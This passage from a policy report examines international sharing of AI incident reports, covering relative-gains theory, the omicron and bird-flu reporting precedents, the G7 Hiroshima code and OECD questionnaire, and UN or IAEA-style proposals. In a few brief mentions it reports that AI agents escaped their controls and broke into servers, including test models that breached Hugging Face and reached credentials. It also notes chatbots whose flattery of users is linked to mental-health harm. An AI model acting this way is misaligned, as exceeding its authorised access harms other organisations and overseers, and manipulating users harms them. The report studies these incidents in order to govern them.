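Other theorists doubted that relative gains matter as often as realists claimed. Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that they impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less when the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. They matter even less with more than two competitors, partly because a state that refuses to deal with one rival may fall behind the others that cooperate. Robert Powell argued that states worry about a partner's gains when the partner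 could turn them into a military advantage. The three continued the argument in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, where Grieco objected that Snidal had used his assumptions to avoid the realist case instead of answering it.

Powell's version seems the most useful for AI incidents, because it allows the risk of sharing to differ from one report to the next. A rival could do little military harm with an account of a recruitment model that rejected disabled applicants, but much more with an explanation of how an agent escaped its controls and broke into a server. Snidal's result suggests that a pool of twenty countries would suffer less from rivalry than a channel between two, although every extra member makes a leak more likely.

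A blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), criticises the distinction between absolute and relative gains itself. When states divide something that both want, a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other, whatever goodwill follows. The post's example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed and left India with less than it wanted. Two governments can use the same incident report, unlike the same territory, but they still have to divide up the terms of a pool, because one country's definitions prevail and one country hosts the records. States that expect to live with those terms for decades have more reason to hold out for better ones, which can make the bargaining harder.

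### When reporters pay for reporting

Reporting an incident can do a country great harm. On 24 November 2021 South Africa told the World Health Organization (WHO) about a new coronavirus variant, soon named omicron, as states are expected to do under the International Health Regulations. The next day Britain announced that it would suspend flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. By 28 November the WHO knew of 56 countries with travel measures aimed at the variant. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in detecting variants.

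Omicron had already reached the Netherlands before South Africa reported it. Dutch health officials later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November. The governments that imposed travel bans wanted time to prepare and may have gained a little, but the bans mostly harmed the countries that had reported the variant and their neighbours. South African scientists still reported new omicron subvariants in 2022, but governments with more control over their scientists might have concluded that it was safer not to report.

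Something similar could happen with AI. If a government reported a serious fault in a model made in its country, other countries might ban the model the same week. Even if the bans were sensible, the next government to learn of such a fault would have a reason to delay reporting it until its company had a fix.

Indonesia's experience with bird flu was closer to exploitation. Around the start of 2007, it stopped sending virus samples to the WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesia expected that it couldn't afford such vaccines in a pandemic, so in the model's terms it had supplied b and saw little in return.

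Companies have similar fears. Gordon and colleagues cite a stock market study which found that some security breaches significantly reduce a company's value. For AI, the evidence is mostly expert opinion. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a private discussion among 36 specialists from 12 countries in London in December 2025. It lists damage to reputation, legal liability and attention from regulators as reasons why organisations don't disclose AI incidents. Participants also worried that purely mandatory systems would attract poor reports written only to comply, and that purely voluntary ones would miss serious harms. Fear of competition law also discourages sharing, since rivals that exchange information may appear to be colluding.

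### Remedies and their weaknesses

The most direct way to deal with free-riding is to give access only to contributors. The WHO's members agreed to a similar arrangement in 2011, under which vaccine makers using the shared flu viruses should give money and other benefits in return. Croxton and colleagues apply the same logic in the tiered access they propose for an American hub.

Requiring governments to contribute reports in return for access could exclude a country with no major AI developer, which may have few technical records to offer but many people at risk. The pool would also lose that country's evidence about victims. Counting reports would encourage members to send trivial ones, while judging their quality would require someone to assess them. A government that submits few reports may be hiding incidents or may have had few. Contribution rules therefore suit detailed records better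 than emergency warnings, which should go to anyone who can act on them.

Gordon and colleagues designed a more elaborate incentive. A central body would charge each member for the other members' actual losses, minus a fixed payment equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. Each member would then want to prevent the others' losses as much as its own. The body would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affected its risk. Governments seem unlikely to give a foreign organisation that much information, or to pay what it charged them.

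Anonymity protects reporters from punishment by removing their names, but it works best when there are many possible reporters, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. A reader who knows the industry could often identify the developer from the date and the type of failure, and removing those details might also remove what others could learn from the incident. Anonymity between governments also hides which governments sent no reports. In the illustration this lowers p, so anonymity protects governments that withhold reports as well as those that report honestly.

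A neutral holder can avoid this by keeping the names to itself. It could remove them from the records it circulates but still tell members how many reports each had sent. The Future Society recommends that trusted intermediaries share anonymised or aggregated AI incident data, and that companies exchanging safety information get protection from competition law.

However, the holder has to keep the reports confidential. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that a security company, NGSS, cut ties with CERT/CC in January 2003, saying the centre had given third parties, including potential competitors, details of software flaws that NGSS had reported. In a separate case, a hacker intercepted CERT/CC documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. A store of AI failures from several countries would attract much more capable thieves. Rival governments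 would also have to agree on a neutral holder. Few organisations are as independent of every major AI power as NASA is of the airlines, and fewer still have the expertise to understand the reports.

Members can also share fixes before causes. A government would first tell others which setting to change or which version to withdraw, and explain the failure later, once the explanation had become less dangerous. This reduces both the cost and the benefit of sharing, and in the illustration only their ratio matters. Halving both would leave the required d unchanged, but a short advisory that cut c from 4 to 1 and b from 10 to 5 would lower it from 0.4 to 0.2, or from 0.77 to 0.56 when p is 0.2.

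A fix can also reveal the cause of an incident. Attackers routinely compare old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that an update repaired, and a new filter on an AI model may point to what it is meant to block. But recipients who don't know the cause can't easily check that a fix works on their own systems. If a model's behaviour has no reliable fix, the sender can only advise others to restrict or stop using the model, which is the advice most likely to lead to bans like those that followed South Africa's report.

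## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and its OECD reporting framework, 2023–2026

The G7's Hiroshima process began at the group's summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. It led in October 2023 to a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and in 2025 to a public questionnaire about how they apply it. A company that takes part runs almost none of the risks that South Africa ran, because it never has to disclose a particular incident.

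### What developers agree to do about incidents

Under Action 4 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, developers should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" among themselves and with industry, governments, civil society and academia. This includes sharing evaluation reports, information on safety and security risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. A developer could know most of this before anything had gone wrong, so in the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Action 4 is mainly about information sharing, although its title mentions incidents. Developers should also share the information with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property.

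Action 2 asks developers to watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse after release, and to deal with what they find. The G7 encourages them to consider rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and to keep "appropriate documentation of reported incidents". A developer that followed both actions would have a record of incidents and share some of what it had learned, but would decide for itself what to share, when and with whom.

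The G7 did not name an authority to receive incident reports or set a deadline for sending them. NIS2, by comparison, specifies where European companies must report cyber incidents and by when. The G7 also did not define an incident, so one developer could count near misses while another counted only confirmed harm, and both could say they followed the code. A developer that ignores the code faces no penalty.

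Some of this vagueness was probably deliberate. The G7 offered the code as guidance until governments wrote more lasting rules, and it accepted that countries would apply it in different ways. All 11 actions are for organisations that develop AI, so a ministry that receives a report has no duty under the code to tell its counterparts abroad. Governments would have to fix that together, whereas any one of them can name a regulator and set a deadline at home.

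### From the code to a questionnaire

The G7 had promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations applied it. Italy took this up during its 2024 G7 presidency, and ministers asked the OECD to do the work after a meeting in Trento that March. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The G7 saw the results on 18 September.

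The OECD launched the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that had committed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first 19 reports came out that spring. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the organisations that reported, including a preparatory school. Amazon is not on the list. Later submissions brought the first round to 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

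In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of 20 submissions. The OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes companies adding incident response plans to their existing governance and showing a greater willingness to share lessons from failures. The evidence for this greater willingness, which would help a future pool, is weak. The OECD had no earlier round of reports to compare these with, and companies have a strong incentive to sound willing in public reports.

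The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version simplified the questions, partly to attract smaller firms, and added material on AI agents. It also gave separate sets of questions to model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had already pledged to complete a report, and that reports submitted by 1 September would feed into its next analytical review. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from October 2026, does not refer to that review and still uses the first round to assess the companies' answers.

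### The questions on incidents

Version 1 has 39 questions in seven sections. Eight of them mention incidents, and the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* words them as follows, with some paraphrase here for length:

| Question | What the company has to describe |
|---|---|
| 1b | How it identifies and evaluates "risks such as vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse" |
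| 1d | Whether it uses "incident reports, including reports shared by other organizations", to identify risks (yes or no) |
| 1e | Whether it makes "vulnerability and incident reporting mechanisms accessible to a diverse set of stakeholders", and whether it rewards responsible disclosure |
| 1f | Whether it has "mechanisms to receive reports of risks, incidents or vulnerabilities by third parties" |
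| 2h | How it addresses incidents and misuse "across the AI lifecycle", including after deployment |
| 4d | "Are steps taken to address reported incidents documented and maintained internally? If so, how?" |
| 4e | How it shares "relevant information about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks, and misuse with others" |
| 4f | Whether and how it shares information about incidents, "as appropriate, with relevant other stakeholders", and whether it does so publicly |

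Only one of the 39 questions names governments: 3b, which is about sharing the results of risk evaluations. The questions on incidents can cover governments only under "others" or "relevant other stakeholders". The OECD's wording is therefore vaguer than the G7's Action 4, which mentions both governments and public authorities. A company can answer all eight questions in full without disclosing how many incidents it had, what happened in any of them, or whether it told a government.

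According to Saeri and colleagues, the OECD replaced open-ended questions with structured ones in version 2.0 and now asks explicitly about systemic risks, with indicative thresholds. One question invites organisations to describe settings in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. On its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page for the new version, the OECD still describes the questions as a guide to reporting on practices and policies, including those for incident reporting.

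### What companies told the OECD

Of the three large American developers considered here, OpenAI described its handling of incidents most fully. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI logs significant incidents, investigates them and writes reviews of the root cause and corrective action. It shares the lessons with its own teams and uses the records in audits. It may also inform business customers, partners or researchers, make "regulatory or legal disclosures, where required", or publish a post about an incident with a broader impact. It decides how much to disclose by weighing transparency against security and confidentiality. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI says it gives some of its findings on malicious use to other companies and "relevant authorities", but it doesn't name any.

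A pool of incident records would need the root-cause reviews that OpenAI describes, so at least one company has such records. OpenAI occasionally publishes a postmortem and shares insights about threats with other AI labs, so some of the lessons reach outsiders. But apart from legally required disclosures, it describes no regular way for a government to receive the reviews. OpenAI's answers would also be the same after the Hugging Face breach.

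Anthropic wrote much less, and most of the answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refer the reader to sections of the Transparency Hub on its website. On sharing information about incidents, Anthropic adds that it has signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. Like OpenAI, it answered yes to the question about using incident reports.

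Google cites the same agreement in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission. It also says it has described incidents on its blog and on the status page for its cloud service, where customers look up outages. Neither Anthropic nor Google names a government that receives its incident reports.

Google has a separate policy on telling governments about dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, describes it in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Google DeepMind aims to inform the appropriate authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety and has reached one of the company's critical capability levels, which mark abilities that could cause severe harm. This test does not depend on whether an incident has occurred. The institute found no published Google DeepMind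 framework for reporting serious incidents.

Japanese firms made up the largest national group in the first round. NEC, an electronics and IT company, explains in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it identifies AI risks by following the flow of data through a system, and adds them to its company-wide list of business risks where necessary. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, found a similar pattern among telecommunications and IT services firms, which tended to fit AI into their existing risk management and wrote little about problems specific to AI. Such a firm may handle incidents very well, but if it files a model's failure alongside server outages and data leaks, someone would have to pick out the AI incidents if a government later wanted them.

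Companies publish how they handle incidents through the Hiroshima process, but governments do not exchange incident records through it, and the OECD did not design the reporting framework for that purpose. The OECD publishes every submission in full, and in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* it tells organisations to leave out confidential or proprietary data. That is sensible for a public document, but it excludes most of the technical detail that makes an incident useful to other developers. The OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes three to four hours to complete, which would be very little time to describe even one complicated failure properly.

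The OECD can also ask an organisation for supporting information, which remains unpublished. This is the closest the framework comes to a confidential channel. But the information is meant to support the published submission, and the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* do not provide for passing the information to governments.

### Are the reports worth comparing?

Supporters of the framework defend it on more modest grounds than pooling incident reports. In its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), Business at OECD, which represents companies at the OECD, welcomed a common format that would make companies' handling of risk easier to compare. It also hoped for more consistent expectations across countries, since multinational companies would rather not explain themselves differently in each one. It stressed that participation is voluntary.

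Writing the report can help a company even if nobody outside reads it. Participants told the OECD that the work had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. This could help with incidents, because a company that has worked out who handles them will probably respond faster.

Submissions to the framework have proved difficult to compare. Bogen and colleagues, mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed 24 submissions, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also covered particular models, and one focused on models. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones, and they rarely gave figures that would let a reader judge whether a practice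 worked.

The reviewers blame some of this on the questions, many of which prompt a company to confirm that it does something without explaining how. They also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have and relied on documents they had already published. A third of the submissions used links heavily. This is a particular problem with incidents because a company can revise the linked page afterward, and readers then can't tell what it had promised before.

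The OECD secretariat checks that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not whether the answers are true. The organisation itself attests that the information is accurate. The OECD states that being listed does not certify compliance with the code, but it can remove an organisation from the list for giving false information or acting inconsistently with its report. Removal would at least embarrass a well-known company, but the OECD would usually have to learn of the problem from a journalist, a regulator or a former employee.

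Saeri and colleagues, a team based mostly at MIT, further object that the OECD framework doesn't ask which risks an organisation faces or which measure addresses which risk. This is still true of version 2.0, so a company could complete the whole report without naming one risk from its own systems. The team examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including any Hiroshima reports they could find. Among the 100 largest, 32% did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Seventy-one reported some measure to reduce risk, but they rarely connected it to a particular risk. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies when the team drew it up, so these figures don't measure how frontier developers behave, though the objection to the framework doesn't depend on them.

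The OECD doesn't require companies to link their safety measures to risks, so a reader can't trace an incident back to the measure that should have prevented it. If an AI agent deleted a customer's records, for example, the developer's Hiroshima report might describe testing, monitoring and an incident response team, but the reader would not know which of these was supposed to prevent the deletion. If the OECD required companies to make this link, an incident could at least show that a stated safeguard had failed.

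Bogen and colleagues would keep the framework and tighten it. They recommend that companies disclose whether any part of their report was independently audited, by whom, and what the audit found. They also want examples of good answers, a minimum level of detail and some quantitative measures. Finally, they suggest that governments take good reports into account when buying AI systems. This might make the biggest difference, because it would give companies a financial reason to answer properly. It would also give them a reason to exaggerate, so it would work much better with audits.

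Participants in the first round of reporting strongly objected to any ranking of reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema Lab, University of Tokyo, 2025) recommended making the reports easier to compare while keeping the framework flexible enough for different kinds of organisation to take part. Researchers at the lab had proposed a way of scoring the reports, and the companies they interviewed objected to that too. The worry about honesty is reasonable, as a company that admits to a weak incident process would look worse than one that hides it. But customers and journalists will make their own rankings if the reports are ever good enough to compare, so a framework meant for comparison can't protect companies from being ranked.

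Climate reporting is the best reason to think that a weak voluntary scheme can lead to stronger rules. Saeri and colleagues recount how companies first disclosed emissions inconsistently, then had a common set of recommendations from 2017, and later faced mandatory standards in some countries. When Britain required listed companies to report emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The Hiroshima framework might follow the same path, but it would first need an agreed unit to count, as emissions reporting has. Companies and governments still disagree about whether a near miss is an incident.

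Even if the reporting framework were mandatory and audited, it would not give governments a pool of incident reports, because some of what regulators need to know can't safely be made public. Saeri and colleagues point out that in most jurisdictions, large companies have no confidential channel for reporting AI incidents unless they are frontier developers or are covered by existing rules on cyber or other critical incidents. They argue that confidential reporting should complement public disclosure, and that only a public record lets outsiders follow companies over time.

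### China's absence and the Friends Group

An organisation can submit a report only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an allied intergovernmental initiative, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so DeepSeek and other Chinese developers cannot submit reports from China. Bogen and colleagues counted nine Japanese and seven American organisations among the first 24 to submit. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each.

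China's absence would harm an incident pool much more than it harms a scheme for comparing companies, since customers can still compare the suppliers that report. Chinese companies build many of the most capable models that anyone can download, and a fault in one could affect users in most of the countries that support the code. Those countries' governments would have no Hiroshima report to consult and, more importantly, no contact in Beijing through this process.

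Participation is also incomplete within the G7. None of the first 24 submissions came from Britain, France or Italy, even though Italy had overseen the framework's design. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework later submitted a report. Meta and xAI, two American developers of large models, were not among the first 19 organisations to report or among those that pledged to use version 2.0. Anthropic and Google reported in the first round but are not on the list of pledges either, though they can still submit reports.

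The pledges did bring in Amazon, the French developer Mistral AI, the Indian IT company Infosys and many smaller French firms. The OECD presented this breadth as the main achievement of the new version, and its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, expected the framework to help AI spread across industries and firms of all sizes. Wide uptake has some value for incident reporting, because deployers often see harm that developers miss. A hospital or transport operator that has publicly described its reporting procedure may also find it harder to ignore staff who report a failure. But a report from a deployer such as the Paris metro operator can't replace one from an absent frontier developer.

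Governments take part through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members support the principles behind the code. By January 2026 the group had grown to 57 countries and one region. A Partners Community of 27 international organisations and companies helps members put the principles into practice and encourages developers to submit reports. The Friends Group does not include China, but it extends far beyond the G7 and gives officials an existing forum for discussing AI governance.

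Joining requires little of a government, which partly explains the group's size. Members endorse principles that companies are supposed to follow, but they do not have to collect or exchange incident reports themselves. The group could still be a good place to recruit members for a pool, since its governments have already accepted that developers should share information about incidents. They would then have to agree on what a record contains. The OECD has a common incident format for that purpose, but companies that complete a Hiroshima report do not have to use it for any incident.

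## Proposals for a UN or IAEA-style body to receive incident reports, 2023–2026

Since 2023, AI developers, academics and UN advisers have proposed a United Nations body for AI, usually citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the World Health Organization (WHO) as a model. Most governments have already promised by treaty to report certain nuclear accidents to the IAEA and certain disease outbreaks to the WHO. China could join a UN body for AI, as could every other country whose companies the Hiroshima process leaves out.

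### The nuclear convention of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant. Swedish scientists soon traced the fallout to the Soviet Union, which admitted the accident that evening. By then its neighbours had lost two days in which they could have tested milk or kept children indoors.

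Governments negotiated the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in the summer of 1986 and adopted it in Vienna on 26 September. It took effect a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties, including four international organisations.

A state has to report an accident only if the accident meets every condition in Article 1. It must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel, and it must release radioactive material or be likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for another country's safety. A meltdown that stayed inside its containment building would probably not qualify. The government responsible for the plant decides whether an accident meets these conditions, although it has the most reason to play down the danger to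 its neighbours.

That government must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", with no deadline specified in hours. The first notice gives the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. A fuller account follows promptly, covering the type and quantity of material released, the weather, monitoring results and any protective measures. It also gives the known or assumed cause, but only as far as it bears on the release. The IAEA forwards the first notice to all its members and provides the fuller account to any that ask. The reporting state can mark details as confidential.

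The treaty's list of reportable accidents covers those at "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including reactors on submarines, but not those involving nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, a state "may" report accidents that are not on the list. The five countries that then admitted to having nuclear weapons announced that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. They probably would not have accepted a legal duty to do so, because a report with an exact location could reveal where they kept their weapons.

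The convention gives the IAEA no power to investigate an accident that a state has not reported, and it sets no fine for failing to report. A neighbouring country harmed by the accident could take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless either country had opted out of the clause that allows this.

### The decision test in the health regulations

The WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* are stricter. WHO members rewrote the regulations after the outbreak of SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease. China reported SARS to the WHO in February 2003, about three months after the first cases. This delay did not break the old regulations, which covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

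Under Article 6, a state now has 24 hours to notify the WHO after assessing an event that might become an international emergency. This limit remains in a text of the article that the Council of the European Union circulated in 2024, when the WHO's members amended the regulations. States assess events using an annex to the regulations, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*. They must always report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For any other event, officials answer four questions and must notify the WHO if they answer yes to at least two.

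The same questions work surprisingly well on an AI incident. The table applies them to the breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, with details of the breach from Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*:

| Question in the health test | Answer for the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Arguable. The agents reached internal datasets and credentials |
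| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes. Models under test had broken into another company |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Probably. People in many countries rely on what Hugging Face hosts |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | Unlikely. OpenAI had not yet released the models |

Two answers lean towards yes, so the health test would have required the United States to notify an international body within a day. California's threshold did not cover the breach. The health test covers more incidents because it applies before anyone has established the cause or confirmed serious harm. Its fourth question also counts the prospect of trade restrictions as a reason to report, although after the omicron travel bans many governments would see that prospect as a reason not to.

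The WHO can take up information from doctors, journalists or anyone else without waiting for a government to report. It must then ask the government concerned to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to reply. If the government refuses the WHO's offer to help assess the danger, and the risk is large enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

An outbreak in Tanzania tested this arrangement in January 2025. According to the WHO (2025), people inside the country told it on 10 January about six suspected cases of Marburg virus disease, five of them fatal. The WHO alerted other governments through a secure website on 13 January and published a notice the next day. allAfrica reported that Tanzania's health ministry said all the suspected cases had tested negative. The country's president confirmed the outbreak on 20 January, a week after other governments had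 learned of the suspected cases and six days after the public had.

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is a more disputed example. Health officials in Wuhan sent urgent notices about an unusual pneumonia to the city's hospitals on 30 December 2019, and the notices leaked. WHO headquarters first learned of the outbreak the next day from a post on ProMED, an open website that tracks infectious diseases, rather than from the Chinese authorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. The WHO then asked China to verify the post. The WHO's emergencies director, Michael Ryan, later said that the Chinese authorities had responded immediately, the South China Morning Post reported.

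Governments get some protection in return for reporting. The WHO generally doesn't share their notifications with other countries until, for example, it has confirmed international spread or the reporting state can't contain the disease. The regulations also require the WHO to pass on information that might help other countries prevent similar incidents, so the system involves a little pooling, though it is mainly for notification.

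### The calls for an IAEA for AI

People who wanted an IAEA for AI in 2023 mostly had the agency's inspectors in mind. These inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, which requires a legal right of entry, a list of what each country holds and a way to measure it. The agency also has a role under the 1986 convention, but there it only receives messages and passes them on, which requires little more than a contact list and a duty officer. The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency also run a voluntary exchange in which regulators send each other accounts of what went wrong at reactors. Hardly anyone mentioned this exchange, although it is the closest nuclear equivalent to a pool of AI incident reports.

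OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known proposal in May 2023, when they wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would cover projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They did not propose that anyone report incidents to it. An agency with those powers would learn of some failures during its audits, but only at the largest developers, and governments would first have to agree to the most intrusive part of the arrangement.

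António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only the UN's member states could create one. In July he told the Security Council that a new UN entity might also draw on the bodies that deal with civil aviation and climate science. The aviation body sets standards and audits how well governments apply them, while the climate panel assesses published research and does not carry out inspections. Guterres did not say which model he wanted or spell out a role for incident reports.

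In July 2023, Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and colleagues divided the possible functions among four institutions: one to build scientific consensus, one to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one to spread access to the technology, and one to conduct safety research. None would have handled incident reports as its main job. In August, Trager and another group of colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Its members could refuse imports from countries that failed certification. The organisation could require each country to have a national system for reporting AI incidents, but it would check that the system existed rather than read the reports.

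In 2023, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed proposals for international AI institutions and sorted them into seven types. Incident reports fit best under the type they called stabilisation and emergency response. Most of the discussion that year was about controlling what developers build, and a reporting body seemed a minor part of that project.

### The UN advisory body's two reports

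UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a 39-member advisory body in October 2023. Its interim report that December listed seven functions for international AI governance, the sixth of which was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. For the reporting, the advisers pointed to the IAEA's work on nuclear safety and the WHO's on disease surveillance, rather than to inspections. They did not define an incident, set a deadline or specify whether companies or governments would file the reports.

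The final report, in September 2024, was more modest. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a capacity-building network, a fund, a data framework and a small office in the UN secretariat. The advisers did not yet recommend an AI agency, but they thought governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

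Incident reporting remained in only one line about the policy dialogue. Governments would use the dialogue, among other things, to voluntarily share information about significant AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' ability to respond. This narrow category would exclude every near miss and any failure that a competent regulator had managed to deal with. Meeting twice a year would also be far too slow for warnings. Still, the line described pooling open to all governments, and it would have required very little of them.

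### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two of the recommended bodies in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but its resolution omitted the line about incidents. The Assembly asked the Dialogue to discuss international cooperation and to share good practices and lessons learned, on topics from safe and trustworthy systems to human rights and open-source software. A government could describe an incident under "lessons learned", but none is required to, and the resolution does not assign anyone to collect the descriptions.

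The Panel's task is to assess existing research once a year, and the Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI. The nuclear convention excludes less, since it covers reactors on warships.

All 193 member states had a seat at the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that its four thematic plenaries covered AI's opportunities and implications, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. None was devoted to incidents. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments would have to supply the incident reports, so their priorities matter more here than those of companies and campaigners.

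The Panel's 40 members presented their first report at the same session. They warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it, which is a good argument for collecting early reports of failures. But the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The Panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. It relies on published research for this kind of work, so it would not normally see a health ministry's confidential file or a company's account of its own near miss.

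Neither body therefore runs an incident-sharing scheme or has instructions to build one, but either could still help. The Panel could publish a list of the incident data that its members lacked, and officials who meet at the Dialogue could at least exchange contact details. Experts at a Brookings discussion in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, disagreed about how much to expect. Several saw Geneva as a real opportunity for poorer countries, while others found the discussion abstract. One suggested that the UN would do best to coordinate existing institutions instead of producing new frameworks.

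### China's organisation and Trump's refusal

China has been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later in Shanghai, where it is likely to have its headquarters. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and at the 2026 launch they presented China as a partner that helps other countries develop their own AI. China's 2025 action plan favoured threat sharing and emergency response, so the organisation could take these up, but officials have not mentioned them when promoting it.

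Some experts at the Brookings discussion dismissed the organisation as more about optics than commitments. They noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined. Without the United States or Europe, it would receive few reports about the most capable American models, though it might learn a good deal about the many Chinese models its members use. But members that depend on China for those models might hesitate to report faults to an office in Shanghai.

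Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the Panel's members. The United States did take part in the Geneva session, where an adviser from Kratsios's office spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

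Donald Trump voiced the refusal himself on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on a word he used next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation" of SI, his administration's name for all AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has the same wording, from White House pool reports. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026), an Associated Press story, has him opposing "globalist" efforts, as does a Turkish-language report from Anadolu Agency. "Globalist" would mean he was objecting to international bodies in particular,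 while "robust" would mean he was rejecting strict rules of any origin.

Either word would rule out an agency like the one OpenAI's leaders described. It is less clear that Trump was rejecting an office that only receives reports, because such an office regulates nobody. IANS noted that he named no specific rule. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence when he met Xi Jinping that day. His government had agreed to an incident channel with China two months earlier. He seems to object to authority over American companies much more than to messages between governments, but a UN office would have to convince him that it would never gain that authority.

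### Fallout and other evidence

Concealment failed at Chernobyl because fallout can be detected and traced from abroad. Any country with a detector can measure it, infer the kind of source from the mix of radioactive elements, and use weather records to work out where it came from. A government deciding whether to hide such an accident knows that its neighbours will almost certainly find out, so p in the earlier illustration of reciprocity is close to 1.

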